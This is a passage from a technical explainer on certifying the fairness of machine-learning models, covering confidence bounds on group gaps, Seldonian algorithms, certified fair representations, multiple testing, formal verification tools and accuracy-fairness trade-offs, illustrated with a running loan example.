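3. Run the model on the third part, the certification data, and compute an upper confidence bound on the gap.
4. Issue a certificate if the bound is at most ε, and otherwise refuse.

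The size of the network does not affect the bound. The lender fixed the model without looking at the certification data, so each decision in those data is like one answer in an opinion poll, and the lender only has to estimate a percentage in each group.

Keeping the model fixed includes keeping the number format that the hardware uses. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, used a language model with 24 billion parameters to classify census records by employment. When they ran it in FP8, an 8-bit format, instead of 32-bit arithmetic, the share of people it selected rose from 45% to 54%, and the demographic parity gap between the sexes fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417. With a tolerance ε of 0.05, the model failed in 32-bit arithmetic and passed in FP8. Milder changes, which left the stored weights untouched, altered some individual decisions but did not change whether the model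 passed in the main tests. Wherever the result did change, the confidence interval included the tolerance. Requiring the whole interval to be below ε therefore gives some protection, but it is safer to compute the certificate on the software and hardware that will make the real decisions.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule in step 4 and issues a certificate whenever the confidence interval for the disparity contains zero. Under this rule, a model with a real gap is more likely to pass when the auditor has less data. Suppose an auditor samples 25 people from each group and finds 12 approvals in A and 7 in B. The gap is 0.20, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.46. The interval contains zero, so the model passes, even though the interval also includes gaps as large as 0.46. With 100,000 people in each group, a model with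 a gap of only 0.01 would fail.

In a very small group, a test for disparity can't find a significant difference even if the model rejects everyone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how high a group's rejection rate must be, given its size, before a test can detect a difference from the overall rate. For example, if the lender rejects half of all applicants, four rejections in a group of four would happen by chance one time in 16, which is not significant at the 5% level. A nonsignificant result is therefore not enough for a certificate, which should require evidence that the gap is small.

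### The Hoeffding calculation

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for a percentage that holds for any sample size. With n people and a permitted chance of error α, the margin is

√(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

For 95% confidence in the gap, the lender can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each group. Suppose the certification data hold 8,000 people from A and 2,000 from B:

| Gap | People who count | Margin in A | Margin in B | Total |
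|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 8,000 and 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| Equal opportunity | 4,000 and 600 repayers | 0.023 | 0.060 | 0.084 |

If the corrected model has an observed parity gap of 0.03, the lender can certify only that the true gap is at most 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. For equal opportunity, the lender can't certify a tolerance of 0.05 even if the observed gap is zero. Equalized odds is harder to certify because the 5% chance of error must be split across four rates instead of two, which increases the margin for the difference in true positive rates to 0.090.

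The lender can certify a parity gap of at most 0.05 from an observed gap of 0.03 only if the two margins add up to at most 0.02, which takes about 22,000 people in each group. If it samples applicants at random and only a fifth come from B, it needs about 62,000 people in total instead of 44,000. Even with unlimited data on A, 2,000 people from B would leave a margin of 0.03. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures the data needed for a parity audit by the number of people in the smaller group.

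An outside auditor can do all this without seeing inside the network. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had simulated auditors estimate the parity gap of each using 4 to 100 queries. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal layers did. But internal access was decisive in a separate task, detecting a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A certificate based on decisions alone assumes that the decisions come from the model the lender will use.

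### Tighter intervals

The Hoeffding calculation is cautious because it allows for the most variable possible decisions and, by adding the two margins, for both estimates being off by their full margins in opposite directions. Other intervals avoid one or both of these assumptions. In this table, the approval rates are 0.50 and 0.47, and the true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups. The last column gives the number of people needed in each group to certify that the parity gap is at most 0.05 when the observed gap is 0.03.

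| Interval | Margin, parity | Margin, equal opportunity | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one margin per group | 0.050 | 0.084 | 22,000 |
| Exact binomial, one margin per group | 0.038 | 0.054 | 12,700 |
| Hoeffding, applied to the difference | 0.034 | 0.059 | 9,200 |
| Normal approximation | 0.024 | 0.034 | 4,800 |

The normal approximation cuts the data needed by more than three quarters. With 10,000 certification records, it still gives an upper bound of 0.054 for the observed parity gap of 0.03, just over the 0.05 tolerance. For equal opportunity, the lender could use it to certify a gap of at most 0.05 if the observed gap were no more than about 0.015.

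Both the normal approximation and the bootstrap, which estimates the margin by repeatedly resampling the records, are accurate for thousands of people but not for a handful. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small samples and cites Bernstein bounds as an alternative for small samples. A Bernstein bound resembles Hoeffding's but uses the variance, so it is tighter when nearly everyone in a group gets the same decision.

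These sample sizes are also optimistic because they assume an observed gap of 0.03. If the true gap is 0.03, the observed gap will be higher about half the time, and the lender will then fail to get a certificate for an acceptable model. For an 80% chance of passing, the lender would need about 9,800 people per group under the normal approximation, instead of 4,800.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this kind of test into the training algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, if it satisfies

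Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the model the algorithm produces from them, and g measures the behavior the user wants to prevent. For a fairness limit, g is the gap minus ε. Users can enter their own formula for g, such as a limit on the difference in false negative rates between men and women. The guarantee is probabilistic because, as the researchers explain on UMass' *AI Safety* website, an algorithm that had to be certain could never act.

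The algorithm splits the data in two. In candidate selection, it uses the first part to find the model that performs best among those it predicts will pass the safety test. In the safety test, it uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues double the margin during candidate selection to allow for overfitting. If the safety test used the normal approximation on the loan data, a candidate could pass with an observed gap of up to 0.026. With the doubled margin of 0.049, candidate selection would look for models with almost no gap.

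The guarantee counts "no solution found" as a success, so δ does not bound the fraction of returned models that exceed the limit ε. Suppose every candidate the algorithm proposes has a true gap just above ε. The safety test will reject about 95% of them, so the algorithm meets the guarantee, but every model it returns will exceed the limit. Users therefore need to know how often an algorithm returns any model, as well as how often it returns one that exceeds the limit.

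Thomas and colleagues tested two versions with δ at 0.05. The strict version used Hoeffding's inequality. The other used Student's t-test, which relies on a normal approximation, so they call it quasi-Seldonian.

| Task | Version | Returned a model | Broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated job applicants | Hoeffding | In most runs, from about 300,000 records | Never |
| Simulated job applicants | t-test | In most runs, from about 10,000 records | Under 5% of runs |
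| Classifying students by grades, five fairness criteria | Both | Consistently, with enough data | Under 5% of runs |

The student data covered 43,303 people at a university in Brazil, and the task was to predict from their scores on nine entrance exams whether their grade average would reach 3.0. The researchers ran 250 trials at each data size. Fairlearn, software based on the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, often broke the limit when it had little data, even for a criterion it was designed to enforce. The Seldonian versions kept their failure rates low partly by returning no model in many of the small-data trials, and in some cases by returning less accurate models.

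These trials also used loose tolerances of 0.15 for demographic parity, 0.20 for equal opportunity and 0.35 for equalized odds. A tolerance of 0.05 would need far more data. All the classifiers were linear, but a network could go through the same safety test.

In a related experiment, the researchers predicted the grade average itself. A standard neural network overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by 0.27 points. The t-test version kept the difference to about 0.03, within its tolerance of 0.05, and always returned a model. These results are weak evidence of its failure rate, though, because each of the 43,303 runs left out just one student, so they all used nearly the same data.

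*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to effects that appear years later, such as borrowers' savings rates two years after a loan decision. The lender has these outcomes only for decisions made by its old model, so the algorithm reweights them. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 50% of the time and the new one would do so 80% of the time, each such approval counts 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times. This requires the old model to have at least occasionally made every decision that the new one might make for each kind of applicant, which a model with a fixed approval threshold doesn't do. The guarantee also assumes that the world hasn't changed since the lender collected the data, which is a strong assumption over several years. The Shifty algorithm, covered in a later section, relaxes that assumption for other fairness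 criteria.

### Certificates for representations

A company that supplies data to many customers may want a certificate that covers every model those customers could build. It can use an encoder to turn each person's features into a representation z, and share only z. If z reveals little about group membership, no model that uses only z can treat the groups very differently.

Suppose an encoder puts everyone into one of three cells, and customers see only the cell:

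| Cell | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The least fair rule approves the people in cell 1 and rejects those in cell 3, which gives a parity gap of 0.20 whatever it does with cell 2. No classifier, however complex, can have a larger gap. As in adversarial training, the bound depends on how accurately an adversary can guess a person's group. The best guess from the cell is right 60% of the time, averaged over the two groups, so the largest possible gap is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20.

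A neural encoder can give every person a different z, so nobody can count how many people from each group share a value. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, solved this by restricting the encoder. They used a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells, and chose its splits to separate the outcomes while mixing the groups. Their certificate has three parts:

- exact binomial intervals for each group's share of the population, from the training data
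- exact binomial intervals for the mix of groups within every cell, from validation data
- a Hoeffding margin for the average over cells, from test data

The chances of error in the three parts add up to 5%. The certificate holds for any data distribution and any later classifier. Using more cells preserves more information, but each cell then holds fewer people, so the intervals widen.

On a dataset of health records, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3% accuracy and an observed parity gap of 26.2%, against a certified upper bound of 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had parity gaps below 39.1%. In the main experiments, the best accuracy with FARE was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than without an encoder.

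The certificates were less useful when the researchers reused representations for five new prediction tasks. For each task, they picked the most accurate classifier with an observed gap of at most 0.05. The certificate was 0.12 in three tasks, but 0.43 and 0.57 in the other two, so those representations would have allowed another customer to discriminate much more.

*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) presents FRG, a Seldonian algorithm for certifying neural encoders to a tolerance the user sets in advance. FRG returns either an encoder or "no solution found". Its safety test bounds the mutual information between the encoder's output z and the protected attribute, because low mutual information implies a low parity gap for every classifier that uses z.

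This bound was very conservative. On Adult, a tolerance of 0.20 required mutual information below 0.0044. With δ at 0.1, FRG returned an encoder in every run and the gap exceeded the tolerance in fewer than 10% of runs, but the average gap was close to zero and the predictions were relatively poor. To get more useful encoders, the researchers raised the information limit to 0.32 and tightened the tolerance to 0.08. The gap still exceeded the tolerance in at most 10% of runs, but the formal guarantee no longer applied, because the theory doesn't connect a limit of 0.32 to a gap of 0.08. The runs are also thin evidence, since there were only ten at each data size, and even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

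A later version replaced the information bound with a trained adversary (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*). The algorithm trains a network to predict the protected attribute from z, measures that network's parity gap on separate data, and accepts the encoder if the gap's upper confidence bound is within tolerance. Across three datasets, with 20 runs per setting, it returned an encoder at least 90% of the time and met the tolerance at least 90% of the time. FARE also met the tolerances, but its certificates were often several times larger than the tolerance. Methods that only estimated their bounds on training data often exceeded the tolerance on test data.

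The new version's tighter bounds assume that the adversary is the best possible, but as in adversarial training, a stronger adversary might find a larger gap. FARE doesn't have this weakness because it covers every rule that its cells allow, so it is the safer choice against a customer who wants to discriminate. The 2025 method, however, gives more accurate predictions when the tolerance is small.

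### Testing again after a failure

A 95% certificate allows a 5% chance of error for one test of one model. Suppose a lender keeps training and testing new models until one passes. If 20 models all have gaps just above ε and each has a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

If the lender plans 20 tests, it can divide the 5% among them and allow each a 0.25% chance of error. In the loan example, the Hoeffding margin for demographic parity then rises from 0.050 to 0.064. A lender who doesn't know how many tests it will need can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving, so the total never exceeds 5%.

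Reusing the same certification data creates a further problem, because the lender can learn from one test how to pass the next. If the lender sees only that a model failed, nothing else in those data can influence its next model, and dividing the 5% among the planned tests is enough. If it sees the measured gap as one of 100 possible values, it could respond to each value with a different model, so three tests involve 1 + 100 + 10,000 possible models. Covering them all raises the margin to 0.087.

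The same correction applies when a lender certifies several models at once and picks the best. Jovanović and colleagues, for example, plotted certificates for many FARE encoders, each at 95% confidence. A user who picks the lowest certificate from the plot no longer has 95% confidence in it. The simplest solution is to choose between models on the correction data and test only the winner on the certification data. Both versions of FRG test only one candidate and return "no solution found" if it fails.

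### Many subgroups

A model can treat men and women equally, and young and old people equally, but still disadvantage older women. With two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups, there are 30 combinations to check. A certificate for all of them is valid only if every bound holds at once. The simplest way to keep the total chance of failure to at most 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which allows each subgroup's bound a thirtieth of that 5%.

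The correction widens the margin only modestly, but small subgroups are a bigger problem. For a subgroup of 50 people, the Hoeffding margin is 0.19 without the correction and 0.27 with it, so the lender couldn't certify a useful limit either way. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that Bayesian models can estimate the gaps in small subgroups more accurately than simple counts, but it proposes confidence intervals because an estimate alone doesn't support the same statistical analysis. The most direct remedy is to sample more people from the small subgroups.

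Bonferroni gives wider margins than necessary when subgroups overlap, because the errors for overlapping groups, such as women over 60 and everyone over 60, tend to be in the same direction. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to account for this. The method resamples the records many times, each time noting the largest error across all subgroups, weighted by subgroup size. It then uses a level that this error rarely exceeds as the margin for every subgroup at once. This margin is tighter than Bonferroni's, but it relies on large samples.

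Auditors who want to find unfairly treated subgroups, rather than certify that there are none, can use a weaker correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags, so at a 5% level, about one in 20 flags may be wrong. Tang and colleagues applied it to COMPAS and found that the tool labeled Black men under 25 as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than average, and white women at a lower rate. The procedure isn't suitable for a certificate, because an unflagged subgroup may be too small for a gap to be detected.

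### Missing and inferred groups

All these calculations require each person's group, and some applicants won't state it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 people in the certification data did not state their group, and the lender approved 250 of them. Among the rest, it approved 3,800 of 7,600 people in A and 893 of 1,900 in B, an observed gap of 0.03. If the 250 approved people all belong to A and the 250 rejected people all belong to B, the approval rates are 4,050 / 7,850 = 0.516 and 893 / 2,150 = 0.415, a gap of 0.10. A lender who assumes nothing about these 500 people's groups has to start from 0.10 and add the sampling margin.

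Lenders can also infer the group, for instance from names and addresses. This mixes the groups together, which usually makes the gap look smaller. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions,

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1),

where a is the share of people labeled A who really belong to A, and b is the same share for B. For equal opportunity, both shares refer to repayers only. In the earlier example of wrongly labeled applicants, a is 1 and b is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6, which is why the true gap of 0.10 appeared as 0.06.

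To correct for this, the lender must divide both the gap and the margin by 0.6. With the mistaken labels, the Hoeffding margin is 0.072, so the certificate is (0.06 + 0.072) / 0.6 = 0.22. With correct labels, it would be 0.10 + 0.084 = 0.18. The lender also has to estimate a and b, using the low ends of their confidence intervals, from people whose true group it knows. If b could be as low as 0.55, the certificate rises to 0.24.

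The formula fails if the labeling mistakes are related to the decisions. Suppose the lender infers group membership from addresses and the network also uses addresses to score applicants. Members of B who live in mostly A neighborhoods tend to get both the wrong label and a higher score. The true gap could be larger or smaller than the corrected one, and a larger sample won't fix the error. A better approach is to ask a random sample of applicants for their group and compute the certificate from that sample alone, treating anyone who declines to answer as missing.

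## Proving fairness from the network itself

A certificate from held-out data has a margin of error because the lender counts decisions for only a sample of people. Formal verification works from the network's weights instead. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a program can prove statements about its output for every possible input, including applicants unlike anyone in the lender's records.

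Checking group fairness requires a population model as well as the network's weights. An approval rate depends on how common each kind of applicant is, and the weights don't contain that information. The population model is a probability distribution over the features of each group. The verifier finds the regions of feature space where the network approves people and adds up each group's probability in those regions. To check equal opportunity, it needs a distribution for the repayers in each group, which is harder to estimate.

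### A network with one ReLU

Suppose a loan network uses only income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and has a single ReLU unit h:

h = max(0, debt − 0.5)

score = income − 0.8h − 0.4, with approval if the score is above zero.

Debt matters only above 0.5. From there, the income that an applicant needs rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8.

In the population model, group A's incomes and debts are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. In group B, 56% of people follow the same distribution and the other 44% have incomes below 0.4. The network approves 60% of the people in A with low debt and 40% of those with high debt, so A's approval rate is 0.50. It approves none of the 44% in B with low incomes, so B's rate is 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.28. The demographic parity gap is therefore 0.22, as in the original loan example.

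Larger networks don't allow such a direct calculation, so verifiers use intervals. Over all possible applicants, h lies between 0 and 0.5, which puts the score between −0.8 and 0.6. This doesn't settle anyone's decision, so the verifier splits the applicants into smaller regions:

| Region | Share of group A | Range of scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.8 to 0 | Reject |
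| Income above 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.6 | Approve |
| Income 0.4 to 0.8, debt below 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.4 | Approve |
| Income 0.4 to 0.8, debt above 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.4 to 0.4 | Undecided |

A's approval rate is therefore at least 0.40 and at most 0.60. Cutting the undecided region into four equal rectangles settles two of them, and the verifier can repeat this on the rest:

| Undecided share of A | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Gap |
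|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.400 to 0.600 | 0.224 to 0.336 | 0.064 to 0.376 |
| 0.10 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.252 to 0.308 | 0.142 to 0.298 |
| 0.05 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.266 to 0.294 | 0.181 to 0.259 |

The first row already proves that the network fails a tolerance of 0.05. But if 10% instead of 44% of B had the very low incomes, the same network would have a gap of exactly 0.05 and would pass.

Lenders have to estimate the population model from data, so sampling error still affects the result. If the model misplaces 3% of the probability in each group, the computed gap can be wrong by up to 0.06, and the proof does not bound this error. A lender with enough held-out records can avoid the problem by counting the network's decisions on them. Verifying group fairness is more useful when no such records exist, for example when the lender wants to know the gap in a hypothetical population.

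### From FairSquare to current verifiers

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) introduced the idea of pairing a decision rule with a population model, treating both as computer programs. Its example was a decision tree for hiring people based on college ranking and years of experience. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) turned the idea into a tool called FairSquare. FairSquare finds regions with a single decision by using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. On a benchmark of 39 problems, it proved one decision tree fair in about two seconds but reached no answer for another in 15 minutes. The benchmark's neural networks had only one or two hidden neurons.

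VeriFair, from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), draws simulated people from the population model and counts the network's decisions. Unlike FairSquare, VeriFair can give a wrong answer, but its users can make the chance of error tiny because simulating people takes very little compute. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 49 million draws per group would put the measured gap within 0.001 of the population model's gap, with a one in ten billion chance of error. Errors in the population model are likely to affect the result far more than this sampling error.

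*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) returns to proofs with no chance of error. Its tool, PV, splits regions as in the example above, but replaces the SMT solver with much faster interval methods and works on the most probable undecided regions first. On FairSquare's neural networks, PV solved four problems that FairSquare couldn't finish in 15 minutes. On the problems both tools solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

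The researchers also built a harder benchmark from US census data, with a network of ten neurons that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, PV could check demographic parity between the sexes in under 30 minutes with up to seven input features. With eight features, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it did not finish within the one-hour limit. The number of neurons affected the running time much less. With four features, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones, though the larger networks were no more accurate and may have learned equally simple rules.

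Real credit models often use dozens of features, so PV is still far from handling them. Boetius and colleagues' proofs also assume exact arithmetic, with no rounding errors, so a lender that runs the network in a coarser number format would need a new proof.

### Individual fairness

Individual fairness, in the narrow sense most verifiers use, means that changing only a person's protected attribute never changes the decision. This must hold for every possible person, however rare, so a verifier can prove it without a population model.

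A network can satisfy individual fairness and still have a large gap between groups. The network with one ReLU doesn't take group membership as an input, so changing someone's group can't affect the decision, yet its parity gap is 0.22. None of FairSquare's decision trees used a person's sex either, but several failed its test of group fairness. Boetius and colleagues consider this kind of individual fairness inadequate because a designer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute.

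The two goals can also conflict. The earlier correction for demographic parity used a threshold of 0.55 for group A and 0.30 for group B. Anyone with a score between these thresholds would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group, which violates individual fairness.

Proving individual fairness is difficult when a network uses the protected attribute. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes two score intervals for each region of the input space, one for each group. If both intervals lie entirely on the same side of the decision threshold, both groups get the same decision and the region is certified as fair. If they lie entirely on opposite sides, the network treats everyone in the region unfairly. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region on the most influential feature.

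One of the paper's examples is a small hiring network that uses interview score, gender and years of experience. Score and experience can combine in 30 ways. FairQuant first certifies the 12 combinations with a score of 4 or 5, then the 6 with a score of 3. The network treats men and women unequally in some of the remaining combinations. For example, it would hire a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but reject a man with the same score and experience.

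Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks and found at least one such case in every one, so none was individually fair over its whole input space. The share of the input space that FairQuant could certify varied widely:

| Dataset | Features | Neurons | Time | Certified fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6 | 10,000 | 101 s | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Adult | 13 | 24 | 3 s | 90.7% | 0% | 9.3% |
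| Adult | 13 | 128 | 4 min | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 71 s | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| German credit | 20 | 124 | 1 s | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |

An earlier tool, Fairify, used an SMT solver and certified less than 1% of the input space for each of the 12 Adult networks in about half an hour. But a high certified share may only mean that a network gives nearly everyone the same prediction. The network in the last row may do this, since it is 69% accurate on the German data, where 70% of people are good credit risks.

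The percentages are also shares of possible feature combinations rather than of people. One German network has over 435 trillion possible inputs, while the dataset has 1,000 people. Every combination counts equally, even implausible ones, so real applicants could be concentrated in the undecided 0.2%. FairQuant could weight combinations by how common they are, but then it too would require a population model.

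### Repairing a network

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use similar intervals to change a network. Their tool, ProF, starts with 100 training records. For each record, it considers everyone with the same features except for the protected attribute, and computes an interval for each neuron in the last hidden layer that covers all these people. The repair then has two steps:

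1. Adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent to shrink the intervals, while keeping the predictions accurate on a few hundred other records.
2. Find the smallest change to the final layer that puts the whole range of scores for each record on one side of the threshold.

For example, if a record's scores run from −0.02 to 0.30, adding 0.02 to every score would repair it but could spoil another record whose scores run from −0.30 to −0.01. The second step therefore solves for all 100 records together as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables represent the choice between approval and rejection for each record.

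The proof covers only these 100 records and their variants. Across nine tests on four datasets, the share of the 100 records with unequal treatment fell from an average of 9.2% to zero, as the proof guarantees. In the full datasets, the measured share fell from 10.6% to 0.43%, but the proof does not guarantee this result. For race on Adult, 1.5% of records, or about 720 people, still had unequal treatment after the repair. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points on average, and each repair took about 18 seconds. The best competing method left 3.0% of records with unequal treatment and reduced accuracy by 3.3 points.

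A simpler repair would be to give the network the same value of the protected attribute for everyone. This guarantees individual fairness for all inputs, although the network might lose accuracy. ProF has a clearer advantage under a broader definition that also requires equal treatment of people who differ slightly in another feature, such as by one hour in their working week. In tests using this definition, ProF cut the share of records treated unequally from 6.7% to 0.5%.

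A network can satisfy that broader definition everywhere only if it ignores working hours. If 39 and 40 hours must lead to the same decision, as must 40 and 41, and so on, then the decision can't depend on hours at all.

### Training a network to stay fair

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) start with a fair network and try to keep it fair throughout training, whereas repair methods start with an unfair one. They give the network tiny random weights, so that it treats everyone almost identically, and use Fairify to prove that it is individually fair. This took between 2 and 38 minutes on six datasets. For comparison, none of the 25 trained networks in Fairify's original tests passed.

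During training, the method randomly replaces some people's protected attributes with other values. Zhang and Sun choose the probability of replacement so that, on average, the updates don't make the network depend on the attribute. They conclude that the finished network is individually fair for all inputs and needs no further verification.

The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion. Its main theorem establishes only that the network is *expected* to remain fair after an update, and the argument relies on a linear approximation that holds for very small steps. Suppose the attribute takes the values −1 and +1, and training assigns one of them at random to each of the 64 records in a batch. The values average zero in the long run, but in a typical batch their average is about 0.125 away from zero. The update can then give the attribute a small influence on the score, which can change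 the decision for an applicant close enough to the threshold. Running the verifier on the finished network would show whether it is still fair, but Zhang and Sun report verification results only for the initial networks.

In all nine tests on real records, switching the protected attribute didn't change the decision that the networks trained for fairness made for anyone in the test data. With ordinary training, the share of people whose decision stayed the same ranged from 26% to 97%. The networks trained for fairness had an average accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training, but on COMPAS accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training them on census data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, whereas an earlier method with a more limited guarantee took 497 seconds.

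These results are good, but withholding the attribute would also have produced no changed decisions. In the example with −1 and +1, the random values carry no information about anyone's group, so the network could hardly learn more with them than without the attribute.

### A fairness layer

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* enforces group fairness by adding a layer after the network's usual output. The layer takes the scores for a batch of people and replaces them with the closest set of scores for which the groups' averages differ by at most ε.

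Suppose a batch has 80 people from A and 20 from B, A's average score is 0.10 higher, and ε is zero. If the layer measures closeness by squared distance, it lowers every score in A by 0.02 and raises every score in B by 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, this is the same as using a threshold of 0.52 for A and 0.42 for B on the original scores. The layer therefore needs each applicant's group as an input, and it raises the same legal questions as separate thresholds.

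Unlike a post-processing step, the layer is present during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it. The paper proves that the layer has a usable gradient almost everywhere and doesn't make gradients explode. Training with the layer was more accurate than applying the same correction afterwards in all ten comparisons, which covered two collections of face photographs and five network designs, by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. On small-business loans, it improved AUC by about 1.5%. It had the lowest error on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic datasets, depending on the batch sizes, but did worse on some datasets with tight limits on the predictions.

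The guarantee applies to average scores, not decisions. In the earlier example where everyone in B scored 0.49, the groups' average scores differ by 0.01, although their approval rates differ by 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.05, the layer would change nothing. The layer can also limit differences among people with the same true outcome, but this requires those outcomes, which a lender doesn't have for new applicants.

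Limiting the gap in every batch doesn't necessarily limit it overall. Suppose one branch of the bank serves 80 people from A and 20 from B, and everyone there scores 0.8. Another serves 20 from A and 80 from B, and everyone there scores 0.2. Neither branch has a gap, but A's overall average is 0.68 and B's is 0.32. The paper proves that the limit also holds for all batches combined if each has the same mix of groups, and bounds the additional gap if the mixes differ.

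Small batches make a strict limit impractical, so the researchers also propose an online algorithm that allows individual batches to exceed it. Like constrained training, the algorithm uses a multiplier λ, which starts at zero. For each batch, it chooses scores that minimize

squared change in the scores + λ × batch size × gap.

It then raises λ if the batch's gap was above ε and lowers it if the gap was below. The paper proves that the average gap, weighted by batch size, is at most ε in the long run. The guarantee doesn't limit the average gap after any particular number of batches. The first applicants get uncorrected scores because λ is still zero.

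The algorithm also uses the absolute gap in each batch, so noise can keep pushing λ up, as in constrained training. Here the algorithm would change real applicants' scores to remove chance differences. Very small batches may have no gap to measure, since about one in nine random batches of ten loan applicants includes nobody from B.

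## Measuring what fairness costs in accuracy

Limiting the gap between groups usually lowers a model's accuracy. Reversing some of the loan model's decisions at random to satisfy equalized odds lowered its accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, but another method might have lowered it less. A lender choosing a tolerance needs to know the smallest loss of accuracy that any method could achieve. An accuracy-fairness frontier shows this by giving the highest accuracy achievable at each size of gap. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines the frontier as every achievable pair of accuracy and gap that no other model beats, where one model beats another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

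### Drawing the frontier

A lender with calibrated scores can draw the frontier for demographic parity by trying many thresholds for each group, computing the accuracy and the gap for every pair of thresholds, and discarding every pair that another pair beats. Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that no other method, including constrained training, gives better trade-offs. Suppose a rule approves a person in group B with a 40% chance of repaying and rejects one with a 60% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves B's approval rate unchanged and raises expected accuracy. The best rule therefore approves everyone above some threshold in each group.

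Under some fairness criteria, the most accurate rule can reject the people most likely to repay. For example, when the difference in precision between groups is limited, the rule may approve only those members of one group whose probability of repayment is below a threshold.

For the loan example, assume that the scores are calibrated and that each 0.01 of score near the threshold covers 0.8% of each group. The frontier for demographic parity is then:

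| Gap | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80.8% |
| 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 80.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 80.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 80.2% |
| 0.00 | 0.555 | 0.28 | 79.8% |

The loss of accuracy is (0.22 − gap)² / 5, so closing half the gap loses only a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it. The first decisions to change are for people with scores near 0.5, and approving them causes about as many mistakes as rejecting them. By the time the gap is closed, the lender is approving people in B with a score of 0.28, 72% of whom would default.

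### What determines its shape

Differences in base rates matter most for demographic parity. A perfect predictor makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds without losing any accuracy. But in the loan example it still has a parity gap of 0.20. The way to close that gap with the fewest errors is to make the 400 bad loans in B mentioned earlier, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 96%. Rejecting repayers in A instead would take 1,600 errors, because A is four times as large.

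Enforcing demographic parity lowers the perfect predictor's accuracy by 4.0 points and the loan model's by about 1.0. The perfect predictor has no borderline applicants, so every changed decision is a mistake, and its accuracy falls in a straight line as the allowed gap shrinks. It is still far more accurate than the loan model at every gap. Better prediction can therefore increase the accuracy lost to demographic parity, whereas the loss from equalized odds disappears as prediction becomes perfect.

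Equalized odds lowers accuracy mainly because the scores predict repayment better for some groups than for others, and the lender has to hold every group to the error rates of the worst-predicted one. Total accuracy doesn't show which groups lose accuracy as a result. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) keeps the groups' accuracies separate and derives the shape of the frontier from three models: the most accurate one for each of two groups and the fairest one.

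### Comparing 11,000 models

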